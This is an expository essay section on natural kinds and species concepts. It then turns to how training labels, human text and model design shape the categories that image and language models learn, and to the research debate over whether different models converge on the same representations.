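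Species raise two further problems for Boyd's theory. The theory is designed to explain why members of a kind resemble each other, but members of a species also differ in regular ways. A caterpillar has little in common with the butterfly it becomes, and a peacock has little in common with a peahen. Biologists also normally treat a species as a lineage, held together by descent, whereas Boyd makes similarity the final test. If explorers found animals on another planet that matched wolves in every detail, most biologists would deny that they were wolves, but it is hard to see why they wouldn't count as wolves by Boyd's test.

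### Dupré and the many species concepts

Different mechanisms can also produce different groupings. Biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of "species". The Biological Species Concept groups organisms that can breed together and have fertile offspring. The Phylogenetic Species Concept groups those with a unique shared ancestry, and the Ecological Species Concept groups those that occupy the same niche, which is roughly how they use their environment to survive.

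Dogs and wolves can have fertile pups together, so the first definition supports a good case for a single species. The ecological definition supports a good case for two, because wolves hunt wild prey and most dogs live on what people feed them or throw away. Ancestry fits either answer, since dogs seem to descend from an ancient population of wolves, and a biologist can treat them as a separate branch or as part of a larger branch that includes living wolves. In other cases the definitions give very different totals. When taxonomists applied a phylogenetic concept to one set of 15 amphibian species, they ended up with 140.

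John Dupré concludes that the world contains countless real divisions, which cut across one another, and that people's interests determine which ones they use. He calls this promiscuous realism. It resembles James's view, but Dupré denies being a conventionalist. What dogs and wolves eat and whether they can interbreed do not depend on anyone's interests. He extends the point to everyday categories, such as the gardener's category of lilies, which includes the calla even though botanists put it outside the lily genus. Dupré thinks both groupings are legitimate.

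Critics object that this view allows any classification at all. Pluralists reply that a species concept has to meet ordinary scientific standards, such as consistency and testability. The Biological Species Concept, for instance, relies on the assumption that only interbreeding produces stable lineages. Biologists can test this, and asexual organisms are a serious problem for it. Most living things reproduce without sex, so a biologist who accepted only this concept would have to say that most organisms belong to no species. The reply works better for biology than for cookery or gardening, where Dupré also allows kinds but the standards they must meet are less clear.

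Other biologists and philosophers still hope for a single species concept. Kevin de Queiroz suggests that a species is any separately evolving lineage, and that interbreeding, ancestry and niche are only evidence of where one lineage ends and the next begins. The dispute over dogs and wolves would then be about evidence. But biologists would still need a standard for deciding whether the two have become separate lineages, and the available standards conflict. Matthew Barker looks for unity in what the mechanisms do together. In a South American plant, selection for an attractive flower colour brings more pollinators, which spread genes more widely between populations and so hold the species together. If mechanisms generally reinforce one another in this way, they will often mark the same boundaries. Barker presents this as a hypothesis that needs testing.

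Sometimes people choose between the definitions for openly practical reasons, as James would have expected. Some conservation biologists prefer the Biological Species Concept because phylogenetic concepts recognise many more species, and they fear that limited money would be spread too thinly. Their choice affects which lineages are called "species", but it does not create or remove any lineage.

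Darwin regarded "species" as a term that naturalists apply for convenience, not essentially different from "variety". But he also wrote that the classification of living things into groups within groups was "evidently not arbitrary like the grouping of the stars in constellations". In his view, the branches of the family tree are real, even if people decide which branches to call species. Biologists who disagree about whether to group huskies with wolves are choosing between two or three candidate groupings, all of which correspond to something in the animals' history or way of life. None of their definitions groups huskies with lynxes while leaving out wolves.

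### What any learner needs

The sixteen sets of animals can also be used to test prediction. Suppose a learner knows whether the husky, the wolf and the cat each have an unfamiliar property and must guess whether the lynx has it. Whatever she has observed, exactly two of the sixteen sets fit, one with the lynx and one without. Any method of guessing will be right about one and wrong about the other, so she will be right for eight of the sixteen sets. Cullen Schaffer proved a general version of this in 1994. Averaged over every possible yes-or-no rule, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than random guessing.

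To do better, a learner must therefore expect some patterns more than others, which computer scientists call having an inductive bias. Such a bias can succeed because the sixteen sets, which the average treats as equally common, are not equally common in the world. The cat and the lynx share many properties of claws, teeth and skulls that the two canines lack, because the two cats inherited them from the same ancestors. Properties that belong only to the husky and the lynx are rare. A learner that expects relatives to be alike will therefore be right about anatomy much more than half the time, while one that expects lusky animals to be alike will do badly.

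A learner can find real groupings in the world without being human or having a human bias. Bees see ultraviolet markings on flowers that people cannot, so they start with a different standard of similarity. That standard still leads them to nectar, because plants whose markings attracted pollinators left more descendants. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* distinguishes kinds, which are groupings in the world, from the categories that represent them. A bee's categories and a botanist's may both match real groupings and still differ from each other.

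Causal structure makes some biases more successful than others, but the best bias depends on what the learner has to predict. Relatedness is a good guide to the shape of an animal's skull, but grouping the husky with the cat is more useful for predicting whether an animal will take food from a stranger's hand. That grouping also has a causal basis, in thousands of years of domestication, and would be what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a real pattern. Conventionalists are wrong if they think that any grouping would do as well as any other. James's more modest claim, that several groupings fit the facts and people choose among them according to their interests, still holds for animals but is much less convincing for chlorine and argon.

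## How do human labels and human text shape what a model learns?

The best way to group animals depends on what a learner has to predict, and people decide what a network has to predict, often by labeling its training data. Someone who labels a photograph of a husky "dog" specifies the answer the network should give. Such labels can also affect what the network learns that huskies and poodles have in common, and whether it keeps track of the difference between them, even though the labels specify neither.

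### What a label rewards

From the activation vector in its last layer, the animal network computes one score each for dog, wolf and cat. It then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a photograph of a husky scores 2 for dog, 1 for wolf and 0 for cat. The probability of dog is

e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67.

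Most classifiers learn by reducing cross-entropy, which for one photograph is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. In this example it is 0.41. If training raises the dog score to 5 and leaves the other two alone, *p* rises to 0.98 and the cross-entropy falls to 0.02. The cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even after the network gets every training photograph right.

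Breeds do not appear in this formula. If a husky and a poodle get the same three scores, their cross-entropy is the same whether their activation vectors are identical or far apart. The loss therefore does not directly train the network to distinguish the breeds. The network may still learn some differences between them, for example because it has to use a husky's markings to avoid classifying it as a wolf.

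### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied classifiers that kept training after they had stopped making errors on their training images. They trained 480 networks across three designs and seven image collections, and measured the most accurate one for each combination. Late in training, the last-layer activation vectors of the images in each class moved towards their average, the class mean. The class means also spread out until they were about equally far from the overall average, with the same angle between any two. The researchers called this neural collapse.

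A short calculation gives the angle. Take *C* class means and subtract the overall average from each. If every class has the same number of images, the resulting vectors add up to zero. If each has length *r* and any two meet at an angle θ, the squared length of their sum is

C r² + C(C − 1) r² cos θ = 0, so cos θ = −1/(C − 1).

With two classes, the cosine between the class means is −1, so they point in opposite directions. With ten classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. With a thousand classes, the angle is just over 90 degrees.

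In this arrangement, every pair of classes is equally similar. If a network had separate classes for huskies, malamutes and lorries, full collapse would put huskies as far from malamutes as from lorries. Watanabe reached a similar result by counting every possible property equally. Here the equal distances come from the labels, which distinguish huskies from both malamutes and lorries but don't indicate which mistake would be worse.

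Real networks only approach this state, and mainly on the images they learned from. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a common classifier's activation vectors do not collapse in the same way for new images. It also reports settings in which more collapse on the training images accompanies worse performance on new images and new tasks, whereas Papyan and colleagues had associated collapse with better performance. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists several conditions that later researchers have linked to the effect, including the network's size and how it learns.

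### What survives inside a class

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether the labels alone determine the last layer, as neural collapse might suggest. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs, giving aeroplanes and dogs one label and cars and frogs another, for example, and trained a network on the five resulting labels.

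By the end of training, the activation vectors had formed five groups, as neural collapse predicts. But each group contained two smaller clusters, which matched the original classes and were still there after 1,000 passes through the training pictures. Yang and colleagues used a clustering program to split each group in two without the original labels, then trained a simple classifier on the resulting clusters. The classifier sorted over 93 per cent of new pictures into the correct one of the ten classes, about as many as the same kind of network does when trained on all ten labels.

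This was a fairly easy test. Aeroplanes and dogs look so different that a network has to learn separate cues to recognise both, which might not be true of two breeds of dog. Yang and colleagues also set the number of clusters in each group to two, so the program did not have to estimate it.

In a second experiment, the researchers randomly split each of the ten classes in two, giving twenty labels. Nothing in the pictures distinguished one half of the frogs from the other. The activation vectors first formed ten groups that matched the real classes, and separated into twenty only after the network had memorised the labels. So arbitrary labels can create categories in the last layer, at least for the training pictures. In both experiments, groupings based on appearance formed before those based only on labels.

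### ImageNet's thousand classes

Many image classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs whose categories come from WordNet. WordNet is a database that groups nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. People had therefore chosen and named the categories before anyone collected the photographs.

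Most researchers who use ImageNet use a subset of 1,000 categories chosen by the organisers of a competition. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers first picked categories at random and then removed the obscure ones by hand. They did not allow one category to contain another, so the list could not include both "dog" and "husky". In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test whether classifiers could make fine distinctions.

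As a result, 118 of the 1,000 categories are breeds of dog, and only three are kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook that reports these counts, says the reasons for the exact choice of categories are "not entirely clear". Dogs also make up more than a tenth of the photographs. Olah and colleagues found a neuron for dogs' heads in InceptionV1, a network trained on these categories. The organisers' interest in fine distinctions may be a large part of why the network developed dog detectors.

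The thousand categories are still in use. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) trains networks on them and explains the networks' decisions using 55 broad concepts from WordNet, such as plant, tool and vehicle. A class's place in the WordNet hierarchy determines which concepts its photographs receive. The same human classification therefore provides both the labels that the network learns and the concepts used to explain its decisions.

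### Changing the labels and keeping the pictures

Researchers can measure the effect of a set of labels by relabeling the same photographs. Psychologists call "dog" a basic-level category because people most readily name things at that level. "Dalmatian" is a subordinate category, and "mammal" is a superordinate one.

Wang and Cottrell (2015), in *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, reduced ImageNet's 1,000 labels to 308 basic-level ones by asking online workers which WordNet categories were basic-level and settling some disagreements by hand. They trained a network on the 308 labels first and then on the 1,000. Its top five predictions included the correct label 82.14 per cent of the time, compared with 80.13 per cent for a standard network trained only on the 1,000.

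About half of that gain came from training for longer, since a network trained for the extra time on the original 1,000 labels reached 81.16 per cent. Starting with 305 randomly chosen categories gave almost the same result, 81.17 per cent. The basic-level labels therefore added about one percentage point, and most of that disappeared if the output layer was reset while the rest of the network kept its learned weights.

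Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, found a larger effect on similarity. They compared a network trained on the 1,000 subordinate labels with one trained on Wang and Cottrell's 308 basic-level labels, using people's ratings of how alike pairs of pictures were, from a set of 120. The basic-level network's similarities accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in these ratings, compared with 38 per cent for the subordinate network's. The basic-level network also grouped dogs in one cluster, while the subordinate network scattered them over several. It separated natural things from artificial ones too, although its labels did not include that division.

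They then simulated a word-learning experiment in which people who see a Dalmatian and hear it called a "dax" tend to assume that a poodle could be a dax too. The basic-level network's similarities reproduced this tendency, but the subordinate network's hardly did.

The labels may not explain the whole difference between the two networks. Peterson and colleagues trained the basic-level network themselves but downloaded the subordinate one already trained. They also mention an earlier network of a different design, trained only on subordinate labels, that matched the human ratings about as well as their basic-level network.

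One of their comparisons helps show where in a network the labels have their effect. They froze every layer of the subordinate network except those in the last block, then trained that block further with basic-level labels. The match with human ratings rose from 38 to 57 per cent, the same as for the network trained on basic-level labels from the start. The earlier layers, trained only on subordinate labels, therefore already contained the information needed to group the breeds together. At least in this network, the layers near the output depended most on which labels people chose.

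Training a network on finer labels can improve its accuracy on a coarse task. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, trained networks with either coarse or fine labels and tested them all on the coarse task. For example, one network learned only "dog" and "cat", while another learned five breeds of each and got credit for any breed of the right animal.

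| Coarse task | Trained on coarse labels | Trained on fine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 98.42% (2 labels) | 99.20% (10 labels) |
| Dog or cat | 92.68% (2 labels) | 94.67% (10 labels) |
| Fruit or vegetable | 89.65% (2 labels) | 93.15% (17 labels) |
| Ten groups of animals | 81.42% (10 labels) | 83.44% (50 labels) |
| Twenty mixed groups | 85.04% (20 labels) | 85.05% (100 labels) |

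On the first three tasks, a network trained on 40 per cent of the photographs with fine labels did better than one trained on all of them with coarse labels. Chen and colleagues think fine labels make a network learn more features. For example, telling a Siamese from a Persian requires looking at the face and the coat, which also help to tell a cat from a dog.

This is compatible with Peterson and colleagues' results because the two experiments measured different things. Fine labels give a network more distinctions to use, but they also reward it for separating the breeds, which makes its overall measure of similarity less like a person's.

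Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, tried even coarser labels. They used photographs of 30 basic-level categories, such as lion, gazelle and banana, which fall into 10 superordinate ones, such as mammal and fruit. They trained one network on only the 10 superordinate labels, which did not distinguish lions from gazelles. The network still largely separated the 30 basic-level categories. A probe trained to recover them was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a network trained directly on the 30 labels.

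Ahn and colleagues also found that the order of the labels mattered. The network that learned the superordinate labels first, then the basic ones, performed best on noisy and blurred pictures. When naming basic-level categories, it also relied more on shape and less on texture than the other networks, a tendency closer to that of people. The similarities among its representations came closest to patterns of brain activity, but the brain data came from only three people and the differences from most of the other networks were not statistically significant.

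These experiments partly support James's claim that interests select among the possible ways of dividing things into categories. Changing the task changed which things a network treated as alike, even though the pictures stayed the same. But a network often kept distinctions that its task did not require, and researchers could recover them.

### Networks trained without labels

A stricter test is to train models without labels. In 2014, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* found that models trained with few or no labels did not reproduce the category structure in a part of the brain that responds to objects, while a network trained on 1.2 million labeled images came closer. Labels no longer seem necessary, because training methods have improved since then.

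Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, used contrastive learning to train a network to tell individual images apart without category labels. They made five versions of each photograph by cropping it, rescaling it and shifting its colours. Training rewarded the network for giving the five versions activation vectors that were similar to each other and different from those of 4,096 recent images. The network had to distinguish one husky from another just as it had to distinguish a husky from a teapot.

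They then checked whether the network had given similar vectors to members of the same category. For each new photograph, they found the 200 training photographs with the most similar vectors and used their categories to predict which of ImageNet's 1,000 categories it belonged to. The prediction was right 37.3 per cent of the time. A network of the same design trained with the labels scored 58.8 per cent, and one with random weights scored 3.5 per cent. Random guessing would score 0.1 per cent. A network that can represent fine differences between images in a limited space tends to give members of a category similar vectors because they look alike.

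Konkle and Alvarez report that newer contrastive networks with more powerful designs classify about as well as networks trained with labels. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) found that contrastive networks develop units that respond selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. Disabling the units for one of these categories impaired recognition of that category in particular, so the network was using those units.

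The experimenters still made choices that could influence the categories. When they shift an image's colours and require the same answer, they teach the network to ignore such shifts. This helps it recognise a car in any light, but could make it worse at telling ripe fruit from unripe. They also require the same answer for two crops of a photograph. The crops usually show parts of the same object if the photographer centred it, but two crops of a busy street might have nothing in common.

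People also composed the photographs that models train on. Konkle and Alvarez tested whether networks needed ImageNet's close, centred views of objects to match human brain activity. They trained further networks on scenes, faces, a different set of object photographs, and mixtures. The match hardly changed, except that the network trained only on faces did worse on one of the two sets of test images. Konkle and Alvarez also discuss a study that trained networks on video that nobody had composed, recorded by cameras on babies' heads. These networks still matched the activity of monkeys' neurons, though less well. Even this video reflects human choices, because a baby's surroundings are full of things that people made and arranged.

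The voting test uses ImageNet's labels, so, like a probe, it can detect only categories that people had already named. The network could also have formed groupings that have no label.

### Text as a source of categories

Human categories are harder to remove from the training of a language model, because the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people wrote. Its training also uses cross-entropy, with the next token as the label and the whole vocabulary as the set of classes. An image network receives a husky as an array of pixels, whereas a language model receives the word "husky" in sentences where the writer has already decided what to single out. In many sentences, writers also state how people classify things, for example that a whale is a mammal.

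Neural collapse should not be complete in such a model, because the same words can have many continuations and training never eliminates the errors. Related words still form groups. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared the groups in more than 40 language models with data from 1970s psychology experiments. People in those experiments had judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, for instance whether a chair is a good example of furniture.

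Shani and colleagues grouped each model's vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored how well the clusters matched the categories on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large reached 0.60, and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, which predate current language models and give each word a single fixed vector, did nearly as well. Simple patterns of which words occur near which others therefore seem to capture the broad outlines of categories such as bird and furniture.

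The models matched human judgments much less closely on which members of a category are typical. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category's name, and compared this closeness with human typicality ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. A model may encode typicality in a way this measure misses, because the distance between "robin" and "bird" also depends on every other difference between the two words.

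Shani and colleagues also report that the models' clusters are more efficient than human categories, according to a score that combines how much detail a grouping keeps with how spread out its members are. Part of this advantage probably comes from the method, because the clustering program is designed to find groups with little spread, while the people in the experiments were not trying to do that. The researchers suggest that human categories serve other purposes, such as flexible reasoning, which fits James's view of concepts as instruments.

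The researchers examined published copies of the language model OLMo-7B from throughout its training to see when the categories form. Agreement with the human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps and improved slowly after that. The researchers could study only models with public internals, so their results do not cover the strongest commercial systems.

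Agreement between models and people does not show where the categories come from. A model could group robins with sparrows because writers do, or because the birds share many properties that would lead any learner to group them, and the text records those properties.

### Languages that divide things differently

Comparing languages provides a partial test, since they divide things into categories differently. Russian, for example, has separate everyday words for light and dark blue. A model's categories should differ between languages if they come from the words, but be much the same if they come from the things described.

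*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) used names that speakers of ten languages had given to colours on a screen. The researchers ran the names through six models, five of which had learned from text alone. At each layer, they compared how similarly a model represented the names with how similar the colours look to people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was never better than about 0.2. They also compared the arrangements that two languages produced for the same colours, and those scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.7. Both kinds of match were stronger in the early and middle layers than near the output.

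Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learned a partly shared geometry of colour language, which only weakly resembles the geometry of colour perception. A probe could still read colour information from the models, with 96.7 per cent accuracy on one classification task. But the study's scores describe whole sets of colours, so they do not show whether a model separates light from dark blue more sharply in Russian than in English. The languages may also diverge in later layers simply because the model has to produce its next word in a particular language.

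Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, covered more languages and topics, using two older multilingual models. They took 196 basic concepts, such as body parts, animals, colours and numbers, in 81 languages. For each language, they ranked every pair of concepts by the similarity of the model's vectors for the two words, then compared the rankings between languages. On their scale, 0 means two rankings are identical and 1 means they are unrelated. The averages were 0.91 for one model and 0.93 for the other.

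The rankings were therefore almost unrelated, although they were more similar than when the researchers shuffled the concepts. Agreement between languages was lowest for nature and movement, and highest for a group that included numbers, colours, time and tools. The vectors reflect what people write about rivers and dogs, which can vary from place to place even if the rivers and dogs are much the same. Someone who thinks that natural kinds fix our categories might have expected more agreement about nature than about numbers or time.

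These numbers are not reliable measures of how differently people think, because Wang and colleagues gave the models single words without context, and the models know some languages poorly. The researchers had to exclude Javanese because one model gave identical vectors to more than half of the Javanese words. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) raises a similar problem. It compares the colour terms that several models share in each of ten languages, and attributes the differences between languages mainly to how much training data each one had.

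Wang and colleagues also found that less closely related languages differed more, in every group of concepts and in both models. This fits the idea that models inherit categories from a language's history, as James thought people do. But spelling could explain some of it. Dutch and Afrikaans share many word forms, and a multilingual model may process similar spellings similarly. The researchers' measure of relatedness was also based on word forms.

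### Training after the text

After a language model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on example answers that people wrote and on ratings of the model's own answers. This post-training can introduce new categories. For example, a company that wants its model to refuse dangerous requests has to decide which requests count as dangerous, and the examples and ratings teach the model that distinction.

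Little direct evidence shows whether post-training also changes older categories such as bird or furniture. The copies of OLMo-7B that Shani and colleagues examined all came from its initial training on text. Researchers could compare how the same 1,049 items cluster when they use a model's vectors from before and after post-training. If language models behave like the image network with merged labels, items that call for the same response would move closer together, but the differences between them would still be recoverable.

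## Do different models arrive at the same categories?

The labels and text that people supply affect how a model groups things, but a model might form many of the same groups without them. Researchers can look for evidence of this by comparing models that differ in design, training data and objective. If an image network and a language model both represent huskies as more like wolves than like lorries, something the two models have in common must explain it. That could be the world itself, since photographs and sentences record the same animals, in which case human choices would matter less than James thought.

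The strength of the argument depends on how independent the models are. Large models learn from overlapping collections of photographs and text that people made, and many have similar designs, so their agreement could have a human source.

### Two hypotheses about convergence

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only shadows on the wall. In this analogy, photographs and captions are the shadows, and the events they depict are the world outside.

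Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Each task a model must do rules out some representations, so fewer are suitable for a model with many tasks. A larger model is more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions over complicated ones that fit the data equally well.

The point about tasks is a possible reply to James. His army supply officer and his general conceive of a man differently because each has one purpose, but a learner that served both would have to keep track of both how much the man eats and how far he marches. With enough purposes, its representation would depend little on any one of them. But it might do this by keeping nearly every distinction, and then it would not favour one way of grouping things over another. Huh and colleagues accept that special-purpose systems might not converge at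 all.

They also prove a version of their claim for an idealised world, in which history is a sequence of separate events and each event has exactly one photograph and one caption. A contrastive network learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. With enough data, the similarity it gives to observations *a* and *b* (the dot product of their vectors) becomes, apart from a constant,

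PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability that both occur within the same short period. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. Suppose snow turns up in 10 per cent of periods, a husky in 2 per cent, and both in 1 per cent. They would coincide in 0.2 per cent by chance, so the ratio is 5 and the PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. The probabilities are the same for photographs as for captions, because the two match one to one, so an image network and a text network end up with the same similarities.

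Real photographs and captions do not match one to one. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and some sentences describe nothing that a photograph can show. A reviewer gave Huh and colleagues the counterexample "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they accept that models cannot fully converge if their data contain different information. The proof also covers only the events that the data record. If people mostly photograph and write about huskies in snow, two networks could agree perfectly on a connection between huskies and snow that comes from people's habits.

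*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that representations can't converge to a statistical model of reality, because such a model is not itself a representation. This is a fair objection to convergence as a slogan, but it has less force against the proof, in which representations converge to a definite set of similarities that a network's vectors can match.

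John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021. It concerns categories more directly. Wentworth starts from the observation that most details of a system make no difference to anything far away. A gauge on the far side of a gas tank responds to the pressure, and the position of any single molecule hardly matters. If X is the full state of a system and Y is the state of things far from it, a summary f(X) contains everything relevant when

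P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

Wentworth claims that most physical systems have such a summary that is much smaller than the full state, that people's everyday concepts are largely summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same ones. If he is right, a capable network would also find the human category *dog* for itself. James might have asked which distant things count as Y. For example, the pups a husky has depend on its genes, while the distance it pulls a sledge depends more on its strength and training.

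Huh and colleagues' Platonic hypothesis predicts that the distances between items become more similar across models as the models improve, whereas Wentworth's hypothesis allows the distances to differ as long as the models encode the same summaries. It would be strong evidence against Wentworth's hypothesis if capable networks regularly predicted the world well without encoding anything that corresponds to ordinary categories such as dog and tree. Measurements of distances and neighbours therefore test the Platonic hypothesis directly and Wentworth's only indirectly.

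### How researchers measure agreement

Researchers compare models by measuring representational alignment, the degree to which two systems treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. They cannot compare two models' activation vectors number by number, because the layers may have different sizes and their neurons have no shared order.

Researchers often compare two models by nearest-neighbour overlap. For each photograph, a researcher lists the *k* items whose vectors are closest to its own in each model. If *k* is 5 and three items appear on both lists, the photograph scores 0.6. She then averages the scores over all the photographs. To compare an image network with a language model, she gives the photograph to one and its caption to the other. In a set of *n* items, two unrelated models would share about *k*/(*n* − 1) of their neighbours by chance, which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours and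 1,024 items.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, takes all the items' relations into account at once. Let X be a table of one model's activations, with a row for each photograph and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each column's average. Let Y be the same for the other model. The linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top is large when neurons in one model vary together with neurons in the other, and the bottom scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. If each layer has just one neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two.

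The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose two one-neuron networks produce these activations for six photographs:

| | Husky 1 | Husky 2 | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Lorry 1 | Lorry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 4 | 5 |

In both networks, each photograph's nearest neighbour is the other photograph of the same kind, so the overlap for *k* = 1 is a perfect 1. But the networks arrange these groups differently. Network A puts the cats near the huskies, while network B puts the lorries there, and their CKA is only about 0.02.

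### Does agreement grow as models improve?

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared image models with language models, using photographs and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the image models. CLIP, which was trained on captioned photographs, matched the language models best, and further training on ImageNet labels reduced the match.

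The highest overlap was only 0.16, meaning the two models shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. This was about sixteen times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

The size of a model can distort these comparisons. In a set of fixed size, unrelated representations tend to have a higher CKA the more neurons they have. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling the data. They paired each photograph with a random caption, found the best match over all layers, and repeated this many times to find a threshold τ that unrelated data would exceed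 no more than 5 per cent of the time. For an observed score *s*, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if *s* is below τ. A small model with a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10 gets 0.22. A larger one with a raw score of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.20 gets only 0.19, so calibration can turn a rise into a fall.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 photographs and captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that improving models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the exact distances between neighbours or the overall arrangement. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

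*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison varied two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on it. The researchers therefore added a global measure that ignores the size of distances. For each model they found the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. After calibration, this overlap also generally grew with capability.

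They then reduced the credit for each shared neighbour or link according to how much its length differed between the models. If *d* and *d′* are the two lengths after scaling, the credit is

exp( −|log d − log d′| / τ ),

where τ now sets how strict the comparison is. For lengths of 0.5 and 0.6, the credit is 0.83 when τ is 1 and almost zero when τ is 0.01. As You and colleagues made the comparison stricter, both the scores and their rise with capability shrank, for neighbours and trees alike. On their account, models converge on which items are related, at both local and global scales, but much less on how far apart the items are.

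The trees are weak evidence about global structure. A minimum spanning tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, so comparing trees partly repeats what neighbour overlap already measures. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that an image model's tree shared with a language model's.

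Shi and colleagues also question whether the CKA trend really disappears. The CKA expected by chance depends on how many directions a layer's activations spread over. With 1,024 items, it is about 0.10 if both models have an effective 100 directions, and about 0.20 if one of them has 400. When researchers calibrate the best match over all layers, the layers with the highest chance level largely determine the threshold, even if the best match is elsewhere. For one family of language models, calibration changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its direction when the data were prepared as Huh and colleagues had prepared them and the layers were fixed in advance at the middle or end of each model. Global convergence therefore remains an open question.

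They use a lattice, which orders tests of alignment by strength, to explain much of the disagreement. If two models agree on every distance, they must agree on the order of the distances, and if they agree on that order, they must agree on every item's neighbours and on the spanning tree. None of these implications holds in reverse. Neighbours and trees are on separate branches because neither determines the other. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is at the top of the lattice, but their main evidence, neighbour overlap, is near the bottom.

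Even the rise in neighbour overlap may be levelling off. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original comparison with 55 language models. Among models stronger than those in the first study, overlap did not keep rising with scores on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction. Each comparison used a fixed image model, so further convergence might still appear if both kinds of model improved together.

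### Broad agreement and fine agreement

In a small collection, two models can agree on an item's nearest neighbours because the collection contains no closer matches. If a set of 1,024 pictures contains only three cars, each car's nearest neighbours will probably be the other two in both models. With a million pictures, the nearest neighbour in the image model might be another car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it might be a caption that mentions the same make.

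Koepke and colleagues measured this effect by enlarging the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. The overlap between an image model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The image–language score remained stable when the researchers instead kept the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection. At 15 million items, that is 150,000 neighbours, enough to include many kinds of car.

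Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to scale. An item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, so the test compares the models over shorter distances. Koepke and colleagues also say that their test becomes finer as the collection grows, so the two groups disagree less about the result than about how strongly it counts against the Platonic hypothesis. If two models arranged nearby items identically, the change of scale would not lower their score. The score would be expected to fall if language models separate items that image models place very close together. This could happen when two similar photographs have different captions, one naming a breed and the other describing a holiday.

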